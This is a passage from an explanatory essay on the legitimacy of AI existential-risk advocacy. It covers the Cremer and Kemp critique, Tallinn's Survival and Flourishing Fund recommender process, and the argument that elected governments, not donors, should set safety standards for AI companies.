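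People can check an advocate's argument or experiment without trusting the advocate. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments from podcast interviews, and judged that 82% of the pairs about existential risk reached incompatible conclusions, compared with 37% of the pairs about AI and jobs. Since the two sides on extinction mostly disagree about forecasts and causes, discovering that one side is greedy would not resolve most of the dispute.

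### Who gave them the right to decide?

Even a donor who is honest and correct about the danger may lack the authority to decide what everyone should do about it, a problem Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the study of existential risk relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines longtermism, total utilitarianism and the hope of transforming humanity with technology. They objected that a small, unrepresentative group was using values few people share to define which catastrophes mattered most. They wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from that outlook and give a much wider range of people a say.

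The newer public case partly answers the objection about utopian ideals, because it appeals to the wish to stay alive. But a small group still chooses which projects to fund. Tallinn has tried to share that choice more widely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. As he explained on the Future of Life Institute podcast, several recommenders rate the applicants separately and then argue about their ratings. Software divides the money according to those ratings and the weight each donor gives each recommender. This brings more opinions into the decision and leaves a record of the disagreements, but the donors still decide how much each recommender's opinion counts.

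People generally accept that donors may spend their own money on research without asking for a vote, as donors to malaria charities do. Campaigning for a law that would bind everyone needs more justification. An interviewer at Merion West told readers that he had yet to see how superintelligence would destroy humanity, and that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict basic freedoms.

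Advocates whose authority is questioned can ask the same question of AI companies, which are taking a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Tallinn told Manifold that a friend expects the world's future to depend on a group small enough to fit in an elevator. He pointed to a 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that opposed companies building superintelligence without broad support from scientists and the public. Aircraft makers have to satisfy regulators before their planes carry passengers, even though planes are useful and most designs are safe. By the same principle, AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe enough, but elected governments, not donors, should set the standard.
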